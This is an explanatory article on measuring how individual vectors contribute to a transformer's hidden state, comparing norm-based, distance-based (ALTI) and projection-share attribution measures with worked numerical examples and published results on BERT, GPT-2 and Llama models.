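# Measuring how much each vector contributes to a neural network's hidden state

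## How a hidden state is added up, and what the size of one part can mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each layer computes a new list of numbers and adds it to the hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state after the last layer. The final hidden state is therefore a sum of contributions from different layers, from different components within a layer and, indirectly, from different words of the text. Researchers who want to know why a model produced a certain output often begin by asking how much each part contributed to the sum.

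There is no single answer to how much each vector contributes to a hidden state, because two vectors may point in the same direction, or one may cancel most of another. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can rank the same contributions differently. Statisticians have long argued over the similar problem of how to divide credit for a prediction among correlated predictors.

### Vectors, and an example with three of them

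A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow. Hidden states are long vectors (4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta on which much of this research relies), but three entries are enough to show the difficulties. Take the contributions

A = (2, 0, 0), B = (1, 3, 0), C = (1, −3, 1).

Adding vectors means adding their corresponding entries, so the output is o = (4, 0, 1). A, B and C can stand for what three words of a text add to the hidden state of a later word. B and C have large second entries, 3 and −3, which cancel in the sum.

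The norm of a vector is its length. To get it, square every entry, add the squares and take the square root: B has norm √(1 + 9 + 0) = √10, about 3.16, and the notation for it is ‖B‖. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨B, C⟩, is the sum of the products of matching entries, here 1·1 + 3·(−3) + 0·1 = −8. A positive inner product means that two vectors point broadly the same way, a negative one that they oppose each other, and zero that they are orthogonal, at right angles. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared norm. These are all the inner products among the three contributions:

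| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| C | 2 | −8 | 11 |

The squared norm of o is 16 + 0 + 1 = 17, so its length is 4.12. The three contributions have lengths 2, 3.16 and 3.32, which add up to 8.48, about twice the length of o.

Dividing an inner product by the two norms gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures direction alone. It is −0.76 for B and C, 0.32 for A and B, and 0.30 for A and C. A cosine of 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees, is more significant in thousands of dimensions than in three, because unrelated directions in such a large space are almost exactly orthogonal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cosine of two independent random vectors with d entries has mean zero and variance 1/d. For 4,096 entries the standard deviation is 1/64, so a cosine of 0.2 is almost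 thirteen standard deviations from the mean. This baseline makes overlaps look more unusual than they are, since real layers do not write in random directions. When Patrawala and colleagues instead drew vectors independently from the actual outputs of two neighbouring layers, a typical negative overlap between the layers still stood out, but by roughly three standard deviations rather than six.

### The sum inside a transformer

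The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding (a vector the model looks up for the token) and the outputs of all previous layers. A standard layer adds to the stream in two stages. Attention brings in information from other token positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, so *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the recursion as new state = old state + the sum of the head outputs + the MLP output.

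Attention outputs split further, down to single source tokens. For a given destination token, the layer goes through these steps:

1. It normalizes the hidden state of each source token j. Call the result x_j.
2. Head h multiplies x_j by its value matrix V_h, which gives a shorter vector, the value vector.
3. The head averages the value vectors, using attention weights α(h, j) that are never negative and add to one over the source tokens.
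4. The layer places the averages from all heads end to end and multiplies this long vector by a single output matrix.

The last step seems to mix the heads, but it does not. Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks, one block O_h per head. Multiplying the long vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's average by its own block and adding. Matrix multiplication also distributes over the average in step 3, and so the whole output becomes a double sum over heads and source tokens:

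o = Σ_h Σ_j α(h, j) · u(h, j), where u(h, j) = x_j V_h O_h.

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) uses this form and calls u the projected value vector. It is the vector a head computes from a source token, before the attention weight α scales it. Each contribution is one product α · u, so a layer with 32 heads adds up 32,000 of them at the thousandth token of a text. If the model also has bias vectors (constants it adds whatever the input), these make one more term.

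The double sum uses the attention weights as given and does not include the non-linear calculation that produces them from all source tokens at once.

Some recent models replace the plain running total. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) contrasts ordinary residual addition, where every update has a coefficient of one, with two alternatives. In Attention Residuals, a layer receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content. Hyper-Connections carry several parallel streams per token. Under the usual placement of normalization, the hidden state grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports this problem under the name "dilution", and it is one motive for using a weighted sum. Both designs are used in large models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026)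 describes a model with Attention Residuals over blocks of eight layers, and DeepSeek (2026) lists a constrained form of Hyper-Connections among the components of its V4 models.

A weighted sum can still be split into contributions by multiplying each output by its weight and treating each product as one contribution. The same works for several streams if the mixing matrices are held fixed. However, *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to several.

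### Holding the normalization fixed

Within one attention layer, the double sum is exact because normalization happens before the value matrix. Following the separate parts of a hidden state into the next layer is harder, because they must pass through that layer's normalization. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the simpler variant in the Llama models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

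Elhage and colleagues observe that everything in the normalization except the division amounts to a fixed matrix multiplication plus a constant, so most of it is harmless. The division causes trouble because the divisor depends on the whole vector. In the three-vector example, the root mean square of o is √(17/3), about 2.38, and dividing by it turns (4, 0, 1) into (1.68, 0, 0.42). Normalizing A, B and C separately, each by its own root mean square, gives vectors that add up to (2.80, 0.08, 0.52), which has the wrong length and a somewhat different direction.

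The remedy is to compute the divisor once, from the complete hidden state, and divide every part by it. A, B and C divided by 2.38 add up to exactly (1.68, 0, 0.42). *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) does this for standard layer normalization, and *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does it for RMSNorm. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits the hidden states of BERT, an older Google language model, into four terms: the input, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the accumulated biases. When added back together, the terms matched the model's real hidden states to within one ten-millionth in each entry.

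So the sum is exact, but it describes the network at one fixed setting. If A were missing from the example, the root mean square of the remainder would fall from 2.38 to 1.29, and the next layer would receive B and C magnified by a factor of 1.84. Freezing the divisor leaves this effect out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention weights as well as the divisors. They state that their method accounts for the information that flows from one token position to another, but not for why the model moved it. Elhage and colleagues note that contributions that travel through different sets of layers are not easily comparable, because each layer has its own divisor.

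The MLP contains another non-linearity, its activation function. Treating the MLP's whole output as one contribution avoids the problem, but splitting that output further, for instance by the input tokens it ultimately depends on, requires a rule. Oh and Schuler replace the activation function with its tangent line at the actual input, which reproduces the output exactly at that point. Hong and colleagues instead keep each neuron's activation fixed and divide its output among the parts according to how well each part matches the neuron's input weights. Both methods produce parts that add up to the true hidden state, but the parts generally differ. The choice of method matters because MLPs are far from linear. When Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map to each of BERT's MLPs, it left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

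### What overlap does to a sum

The squared norm of a sum expands in the same way as (a + b)²:

‖c_1 + … + c_n‖² = Σ ‖c_i‖² + 2 Σ ⟨c_i, c_j⟩,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The terms in it are the cross terms. For the three vectors, the squared norms add up to 4 + 10 + 11 = 25 and the cross terms to 2 · (2 + 2 − 8) = −8, which gives 17 again. Without B the squared norm of the output would be 19, and without C it would be 18. Each of the two longest contributions makes the output shorter than it would otherwise be.

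The cross terms are a correction when there are three vectors, but they can make up nearly all of the sum's squared norm when there are many. This is because n vectors contribute one squared norm each but n(n − 1) cross products, counting each pair twice. For example, if 500 vectors have length one and every pair has a cosine of 0.2, the squared norms add up to 500 and the cross terms add up to 500 · 499 · 0.2 = 49,900. The sum then has a squared norm of 50,400, and 99 percent of it comes from overlap between vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. If the cosine were zero, the squared norm would be 500 and the sum would be about a tenth as long. A cosine of 0.002 is enough to make the cross terms add up to about as much as the squared norms.

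A cosine of 0.2 is realistic. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found cosines of about 0.2 between the projected value vectors of ordinary tokens, and about −0.2 between those tokens and the first token of the text. Attention weights are positive, so they change the vectors' lengths but not these cosines. When a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens, fewer pairs of vectors contribute much to the cross terms than in the calculation with 500, but the cross terms are still not negligible. Ten vectors of length one with pairwise cosines of 0.2 have a sum with squared norm 28, of which 18 comes from cross terms.

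Between neighbouring layers, the overlap is often negative. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosines between the contributions of all pairs of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they studied, neighbouring layers opposed each other, with an average cosine near −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or mildly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear after 21 percent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it, so the negative cosines are not just a coincidence. Elhage and colleagues had earlier seen hints of something similar in individual neurons and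 heads that appeared to clear information from the stream by writing its negative.

Cancellation has a limit that reinforcement lacks, because a squared norm cannot be negative. For 500 vectors of equal length, for example, the pairwise cosines cannot all be below −1/499. Large cancellations therefore need a particular arrangement, such as one vector opposing many, or two long vectors opposing each other, like B and C.

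### Four questions behind one word

Given this much overlap, "how large is this contribution?" can stand for at least four different questions.

One meaning of a contribution's size is how far the output moves when that contribution is removed. Removing c_i and leaving everything else unchanged moves the output from o to o − c_i, a distance of exactly ‖c_i‖. Norm-based analysis ranks contributions by this length. The length doesn't depend on the other contributions, so removing C moves the output by 3.32 whether or not B is there to cancel most of C.

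Another question is what share of the output the contribution supplies. Shares should add up to the whole, so the cross terms have to be divided among the contributions. B and C have a joint cross term of −16 in a total of 17, and it belongs to neither of them alone. Any set of shares therefore depends on a rule for dividing that term and on a decision about whether a share may be negative.

One can also ask what share of the output's variation the contribution accounts for. Measuring this requires comparing hidden states across many tokens or texts. The answer can differ greatly from the answer to the previous question. For example, a bias vector may supply a large part of every hidden state, but it accounts for none of the variation because it is the same each time.

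Finally, the size of a contribution can mean how much it changes what the network does next. This depends on the later layers, which respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so a short contribution can matter more than a long one. The effect is also hard to predict, even though the stream is additive. If someone adds a vector v to a hidden state halfway through the network, the final state does not simply change by v, because every later layer recomputes its contribution from the altered input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this argument and concludes that only experiments, not the architecture, can justify methods that add or remove vectors.

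Peng and colleagues found that geometrically similar streams can affect a model's predictions by different amounts. In a model with 781 million parameters and four parallel streams, they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the disturbance to the predictions disappeared. For one pair with fairly similar representations, restoring one stream removed 82 percent of the disturbance on average, and restoring the other removed 67 percent.

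When contributions are orthogonal, measures based only on the sum rank them the same way. All cross terms are zero, so the squared norms add up to the squared norm of the output, and the longest contribution also supplies the largest share. Similarly, the competing methods for dividing up variation agree when the contributions do not vary together from case to case. The effect on later layers can still differ, since a long vector orthogonal to the others may lie in a direction to which those layers barely respond. When contributions overlap, even the simpler measures can disagree. In the example, C is the longest, B is second and A is the shortest. Yet A supplies half of the 4 in the output's first entry, while the second entries of B and C, which make up most of their length, cancel in o.

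## The length of a contribution, and its distance from the output

An attention head multiplies each source token's attention weight by a projected value vector, and these vectors differ in length. A token with a large weight therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output if its vector is very short. In early studies of transformers, researchers judged a token's importance by its weight alone. If a head put 60 percent of its weight on one word, they took that word to be the main source of the head's output.

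In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) score each source token by the length of its contribution, ‖α · u‖, where α is the attention weight and u is the projected value vector. Since attention weights are never negative, this equals α · ‖u‖, the weight times the vector's length.

### Attention weights and lengths in BERT

BERT's input has a marker at the start of the text and a separator after each passage. Clark and colleagues reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that many heads give the separators very large attention weights, but that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head has nothing useful to collect.

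To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens, through the 144 heads of BERT-base. Within a head, the standard deviation of the projected value vectors' lengths averaged 22 percent of their mean, and in the most uneven head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator and start markers, commas and periods had large attention weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but their contributions were mostly short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. The largest weights were applied to vectors that added little to the output, which fits the idea of a head doing nothing.

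Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the result does not depend on those tokens.

A second experiment tested attention weights and contribution lengths against a reference alignment of German and English words. The researchers trained a German-to-English translation model five times from different random seeds. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest attention weight or the longest contribution, then compared the pairs with the reference. When they matched German words to the English word the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 25.0 percent using lengths and 29.8 percent using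 weights. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. When they used the English word the model was about to produce instead, the error rate in the best layer was 41.4 percent using lengths and 47.7 percent using weights.

Length was a less reliable guide to which layer to use. The layer with the longest contributions gave the best alignments with the word just read, but its error rate for the next word was 83.0 percent, well above the average layer's 62.9 percent. That layer probably brings in German words that match the last English word, so its long vectors strongly indicate the wrong pairing for the next word.

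### Adding the old hidden state and following several layers

A layer adds the attention output to the token's existing hidden state, so the old state is also a contribution. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) includes the old state in the analysis, along with the normalization that BERT applies after the addition. It splits the normalization exactly among the contributions, using the divisor computed from the complete vector.

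They then compared what a token takes from its context with what it keeps of itself. Their mixing ratio is the norm of everything that comes from other tokens, divided by that norm plus the norm of everything that comes from the token itself. These are the average ratios on the Wikipedia data, with those that follow from attention weights for comparison:

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
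| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the old state assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the old state | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the old state and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Almost all of the attention goes to other tokens, but their combined contribution is short compared with what was already there. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base, and it was higher in models with few layers (37 percent in BERT-tiny, 15 percent in BERT-large). Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this small contribution is one reason earlier researchers could discard learned attention patterns without much harm to performance.

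The researchers computed the mixing ratio by adding up the vectors from all other tokens and then taking the norm of the sum. In the three-vector example, A is the token's own contribution, and B and C come from two context words. B + C is (2, 0, 1), with norm 2.24, so the mixing ratio is 2.24 / 4.24, or 53 percent. Taking the norms of B and C separately and adding them would give 76 percent. The results differ because B and C partly cancel when added, so the norm of a group cannot be calculated from the norms of its members alone.

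Norms describe one layer at a time. To follow tokens through a whole network, researchers often use attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It puts each layer's scores into a matrix, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers. The product adds up the scores of all paths from an input token to a final hidden state. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses norms in place of attention weights in this procedure and includes the second normalization of each BERT layer. It leaves out the MLP's direct contribution because the MLP is non-linear.

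The yardstick was gradient saliency, which scores an input token by how sharply the model's output responds to small changes in its embedding, multiplied by the embedding itself. On a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative (SST-2), the average rank correlation with saliency was −0.11 for raw attention weights and 0.44 for norms. Including the old hidden state raised the correlation for norms to 0.73, and adding both normalizations raised it to 0.77. With only the first normalization, it fell to −0.21, and it fell similarly on two other datasets. The learned gains in a normalization can make some vectors longer and others shorter, so the ranking can depend on where in the layer one measures. Agreement with saliency is also fairly weak evidence, because saliency is only one of several competing ways to assign importance.

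*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, carries a separate vector for each input token through every layer, including the MLPs, and reduces the vectors to scores only at the end. When the aim is to explain a hidden state, the score is the vector's norm. To explain a classification, the method passes the vectors through the final classifier and records how much each one adds to a class's score. In the paper's ablation tests, using the norm instead of the classifier harmed the results more than leaving out the MLPs or the biases did. A long vector in the final hidden state may support a class the model didn't choose, or no class in particular.

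### What the length of a contribution measures

Deleting c_i moves the output from o to o − c_i, a distance of ‖c_i‖ whatever the other contributions are. This holds for any norm. Deleting a group of contributions likewise moves the output by the length of their sum. For example, deleting B and C together moves it by ‖B + C‖ = 2.24, which is less than deleting either one alone does.

How far the output moves is different from how much shorter it gets or how far it turns. The example has all three:

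| After deleting | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance the output moves (the norm) | 2 | 3.16 | 3.32 |
| New length of the output (4.12 before) | 2.24 | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Angle by which the output turns | 13° | 44° | 47° |

Deleting A nearly halves the output's length but barely changes its direction. Deleting C lengthens the output only slightly but turns it by 47 degrees, because nothing cancels the 3 in B's second entry. If o is a complete hidden state, the next layer's normalization removes most of the difference in length but keeps the difference in direction. In that case, ranking the three deletions by norm is sensible, and C matters more than A.

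The norms are misleading when read as shares. Dividing each norm by their total, 8.48, gives 24 percent for A, 37 percent for B and 39 percent for C. The second entries of B and C count toward these percentages even though they are absent from the output. Because a norm doesn't measure cancellation, the scores would be the same if B and C pointed the same way and the output were much longer.

A small norm is more informative than a large one because it limits the contribution's effect. Deleting a contribution changes the output's length by at most ‖c_i‖. If the contribution is shorter than the output, deleting it also turns the output by at most the angle whose sine is ‖c_i‖ / ‖o‖, which is about 9 degrees when the ratio is 0.16. A large norm allows many different effects, so it helps to also report the cosine between the output with and without the contribution. *Attention Sinks in VLMs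 Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports both measures for models that process images and text. In models whose layers all attend to the full input, certain image tokens received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image, but the norm of their contribution was only 3 to 16 percent of the output's norm, and the cosine was at least 0.98. In some layers of Gemma-4 that attend only to nearby tokens, the cosine was between 0.02 and 0.67.

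Researchers in this area still commonly use norms. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied language models that fill in masked text over several steps. They found that in one model, tokens with unusually high attention had value vectors with an average norm of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens. Cunningham and Cirone use norm-weighted attention as a baseline for their own measure, which also takes direction into account.

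Another use is in saving memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it need not compute them again, and engineers want to discard the entries that matter least. Here the simple identity no longer applies. When a token leaves the cache, the head spreads its attention weight over the remaining tokens, so that the weights still add to one. For a single head with output o, deleting a token with weight α and projected value vector u gives

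(o − α · u) / (1 − α).

Deleting a token with value vector u and attention weight α, then renormalizing the remaining weights, shifts the output o by α / (1 − α) · (o − u). *DropKV* (2026) proves this formula, along with a version for sets of tokens. The length of the shift depends on the distance between u and o. If u equals o, deleting the token has no effect, however long its contribution αu was. If u is zero and α is 0.8, the contribution has norm zero, but deleting the token makes the output five times as long.

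*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) scores tokens by the squared norm of this shift after the output matrix is applied. *CAOTE* (2025) also scores a token by the change in the attention output. It allows any norm but uses the Euclidean one because it worked best in experiments. All of these methods measure how far the output moves, but they differ from ‖c_i‖ because the intervention they describe also changes the attention weights.

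### Closeness to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a rival measure. They start from the same contributions as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2021, but score each by how close it lies to the output. The method has the name ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It uses the L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For o = (4, 0, 1) it is 5. The steps are:

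1. Take the L1 distance from the contribution to the output, ‖o − c_i‖₁.
2. Subtract this distance from ‖o‖₁.
3. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
4. Divide by the sum of these results over all contributions, so that the scores add to one.

In the example:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o − c_i | (2, 0, 1) | (3, −3, 1) | (3, 3, 0) |
| L1 distance to the output | 3 | 7 | 6 |
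| 5 minus the distance | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

ALTI gives the shortest contribution the entire score and the two longest nothing, which reverses the ranking by norm. Since o − c_i is what remains of the output after deleting c_i, the second step measures how much the deletion shortens the output in L1 norm, whereas the norm of c_i measures how far the deletion moves the output. Deleting B or C makes the output longer, so ALTI sets both scores to zero.

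Ferrando and colleagues had two reasons for the change. The first was that the norm measures a contribution's length but not its direction. They observed that a transformer's hidden states for different words tend to point in much the same direction, with average cosines close to 1, while the contributions that form them are more spread out, especially in the early layers. Two contributions of equal length can therefore point in very different directions relative to the output.

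The second reason was that a few coordinates of a hidden state are often much larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call these "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite* and show that they dominate measures of similarity. The large coordinates responded especially to periods and to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine between any two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, against 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Squaring makes such coordinates count even more. Suppose 767 of a vector's 768 entries are 1 and the last is 50. The large entry makes up 6 percent of the L1 norm but 77 percent of the squared Euclidean norm. The L1 norm only reduces the problem, since the large entry still counts as much as fifty others.

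To see which reason mattered more, Ferrando and colleagues tested the changes separately. They combined each measure with rollout, deleted up to half of the input tokens in order of their scores, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. A larger fall means that the measure had found tokens the model relied on. The results on SST-2 were:

| Model | Norm | Distance, Euclidean | Distance, L1 |
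| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| RoBERTa | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| DistilBERT | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.332 |

Most of the improvement came from using distance instead of the norm, and the choice of L1 added a smaller amount. This fits the three-vector example, where the Euclidean version of ALTI also assigns the whole contribution to A. Distance did better than the norm for all three models on all four datasets, which included longer reviews and a test of subject-verb agreement. L1 distance did slightly worse than Euclidean distance in one case, BERT on verb agreement (0.372 against 0.374).

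ALTI also did better than the gradient methods in these tests. Its probability drops were on average 58 percent larger than those of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random initialization, ALTI's scores were more consistent than those of gradient methods.

A later comparison, in *DecompX*, was less favourable to ALTI. Modarressi and colleagues replaced high-scoring tokens with a mask token instead of removing them, because BERT had seen masked text in training. ALTI was clearly ahead of *GlobEnc* on SST-2 (an average probability drop of 0.416 against 0.307) and on a hate-speech dataset (0.469 against 0.401). On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ALTI led by only 0.515 to 0.498, and adding the MLPs to *GlobEnc* raised its score to 0.533. On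 a question-answering dataset, ALTI led *GlobEnc* by 0.355 to 0.342. Integrated Gradients beat ALTI on these last two tasks (0.579 and 0.381). Distance does appear to have an advantage over length, but its size depends on the task and on how one deletes words.

Both comparisons test whole methods by deleting input words ranked by scores that are multiplied across every layer. Errors in one layer's scores may therefore cancel or grow, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether distance is the right measure for a single sum.

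### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's formula for a single sum but drop the rollout. They treat the network as a graph, with a node for each hidden state and an edge for each vector that adds to it. Their algorithm starts at the final hidden state, scores each incoming vector by its distance to the sum, keeps the vectors that score above a threshold, and repeats this at the nodes they came from. The result is a small graph of the routes that led to one prediction.

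The usual alternative is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from a contrasting input and see whether the prediction changes. This needs a carefully constructed pair of inputs and many runs of the model. Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with known patching results for GPT-2 Small. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The routes consisted largely of the attention heads that patching had identified, plus several heads that were active on nearly every input. The latter disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The calculation took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

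Agreement with patching is encouraging because patching actually intervenes on the network, while the distance formula uses only the vectors from a normal run. The agreement does not show that the scores are the right size, because the comparison counted how often a head appeared in the routes, which tests only whether its score exceeded a threshold. *The Same But Different* (2024), which studies how models handle several languages, uses both techniques. It describes the routes as having the advantage of not needing paired inputs, but notes that they tend to be larger and contain more generic components.

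The method's speed let Ferrando and Voita study ordinary text. On 1,000 sentences from web pages, they found that some of the most important heads in Llama 2 7B carry information from the previous token, while others join the pieces of a split word. Some heads with very low scores on general text were among the most important for addition. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, discusses both ALTI and information flow routes as ways to trace an output back to its source tokens.

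Unlike ALTI, which adds up the vectors that all heads contribute from a source token before measuring the distance, the routes method scores each head's vector separately and then adds the scores. It does not split the MLP's output. Ferrando and Voita note that MLPs generally receive higher scores than attention heads. This is expected when only the attention output is split into small parts, so the difference in scores partly reflects how finely each output was divided.

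### Objections to the distance

The example shows that scores can depend strongly on how the output is divided into contributions. When A, B and C are separate, A scores 100 percent and B and C score zero. If B and C come from the same word and we add them first, their sum (2, 0, 1) lies at an L1 distance of 2 from the output, closer than A. The sum then receives 60 percent and A receives 40 percent. Merging vectors also changes their norms, but vectors with zero norm cannot gain a majority of the total this way.

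The scores also don't describe how the output adds up. They sum to one only because the last step divides by their total. If every contribution is too far from the output, that total is zero and the formula is undefined. For example, 3 and −2 sum to 1, but their distances from that sum are 2 and 3, both greater than 1. In practice this should be rare for complete hidden states, since the token's old state is usually a long contribution close to the new one, but sums inside an attention layer lack this safeguard.

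Setting negative results to zero also makes very different contributions look alike. C scores zero, as would a vector of zeros, although deleting C moves the output by 3.32 and deleting a vector of zeros doesn't change it. Some of the discarded vectors even point towards the output. In the Euclidean version, ‖o‖² − ‖o − c_i‖² = 2⟨c_i, o⟩ − ‖c_i‖², so a contribution scores above zero only if twice its inner product with the output exceeds its own squared norm. C's inner product with the output is 5, and twice that is slightly less than its squared norm of 11. Even a contribution exactly in the direction of the output scores zero if it is at least twice as long as the output, because other vectors must have cancelled the excess.

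The clipping is defensible given what ALTI is for. Rollout treats each row of scores as proportions and multiplies them along paths, which makes sense for non-negative numbers that add to one. If scores could be negative, two negative steps would multiply to a positive score, which would be hard to interpret. An algorithm that searches for the main routes also needs a way to discard most edges, and it is reasonable to discard a vector that other contributions largely cancel. The deletion results suggest that the rule works well enough for ranking words, even though it describes B and C poorly.

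This defence is weaker for judging whether a token counted for or against a prediction. Modarressi and colleagues object that *GlobEnc* and ALTI give each token the same importance for every class. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their method stops before the classifier. A signed distance would not solve it, because a vector that opposes the hidden state does not necessarily oppose a particular class.

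Cunningham and Cirone make the broader criticism that measures based on norms and distances capture only part of the geometry and neglect interference between tokens. This is right about the norm, which doesn't depend on the other contributions. It is less fair to the distance, because the output is the sum of all contributions, so any cancellation among them changes the output. However, the distance measure does lose the amount of opposition, because clipping removes it.

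When c_i is short compared with o, deleting it reduces the output's Euclidean length by almost exactly ⟨c_i, o⟩ / ‖o‖. This is the length of c_i measured along the direction of the output, and it is negative when the two point in opposite directions. Attention layers add up thousands of short contributions, so a Euclidean ALTI without the clipping would come close to the signed projection that Cunningham and Cirone use instead.

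## Projection onto the output

A contribution can be long and still add little in the direction that the output finally takes. The projection share measures only what it adds in that direction. It is the inner product of a contribution with the output, divided by the squared norm of the output:

share(c_i) = ⟨c_i, o⟩ / ‖o‖².

A share is negative if the contribution points against the output. The shares add to one, because the inner product distributes over addition:

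Σ ⟨c_i, o⟩ = ⟨Σ c_i, o⟩ = ⟨o, o⟩ = ‖o‖².

Unlike ALTI scores, the shares need no rescaling to do so.

A perpendicular from the tip of c_i meets the line through o at a point, and the share is how far along o that point lies, as a fraction of o's length. The rest of c_i is at right angles to o. These remainders add to zero over all contributions, because the contributions sum to o, which has no part at right angles to itself.

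In the three-vector example, the inner products of A, B and C with o = (4, 0, 1) are 8, 4 and 5, which add up to 17.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm, as a percentage of the total | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| ALTI score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection share | 47% | 24% | 29% |

A has the smallest norm but the largest projection share. The second entries of B and C don't affect their shares because the output's second entry is zero. C has a larger share than B only because its third entry is 1.

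Each of these inner products is also a row sum in the table of inner products among the contributions. B's row sums to 2 + 10 − 8 = 4. Each contribution therefore receives its own squared norm plus half of every cross term that involves it. The cross term between B and C is −16, so each receives −8, even though C is slightly longer.

### The four parts of BERT's hidden states

Mickus and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022 because they wanted a number that depends on both a term's relative length and its direction. They applied it to their four terms (input, attention, MLPs and biases) on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament, almost 900,000 tokens.

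The input embedding dominated BERT's hidden states at first, but its average share fell to 0.045 by the last layer. The MLPs had a share of 0.4 or more in most layers. Attention's average share never exceeded 0.3, barely more than that of the biases. The biases were the largest term at layer 11 and made up as much as 23 percent of the final hidden state.

Mickus and colleagues concluded that studying attention alone cannot explain most of what BERT computes, but the figures support this less strongly than they seem to. An MLP works on information that attention has already brought in, and the measure attributes the result to the MLP. The researchers also point out that the MLP comes last in each BERT layer, so its output passes through fewer normalizations than the attention output does, which probably affects the length of the MLP output.

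Their other experiments show that a term's large share of the hidden state is a poor guide to its usefulness. BERT predicts a masked word by applying a fixed output layer to the final hidden state. This gave the right word 57.3 percent of the time with all four terms, 39.6 percent with the attention term alone, and only 1.4 percent with the MLP term alone. The MLP term contains the information, since a new classifier trained on it reached 53.8 percent, against 49.3 percent for one trained on the attention term. But BERT's own output layer evidently needs the MLP term and the biases together, which gave 48.8 percent. In choosing the sense of an ambiguous word, the attention term did better than the MLP term (66.7 against 64.6 percent), and leaving out the MLP term gave slightly better results than using the complete hidden state.

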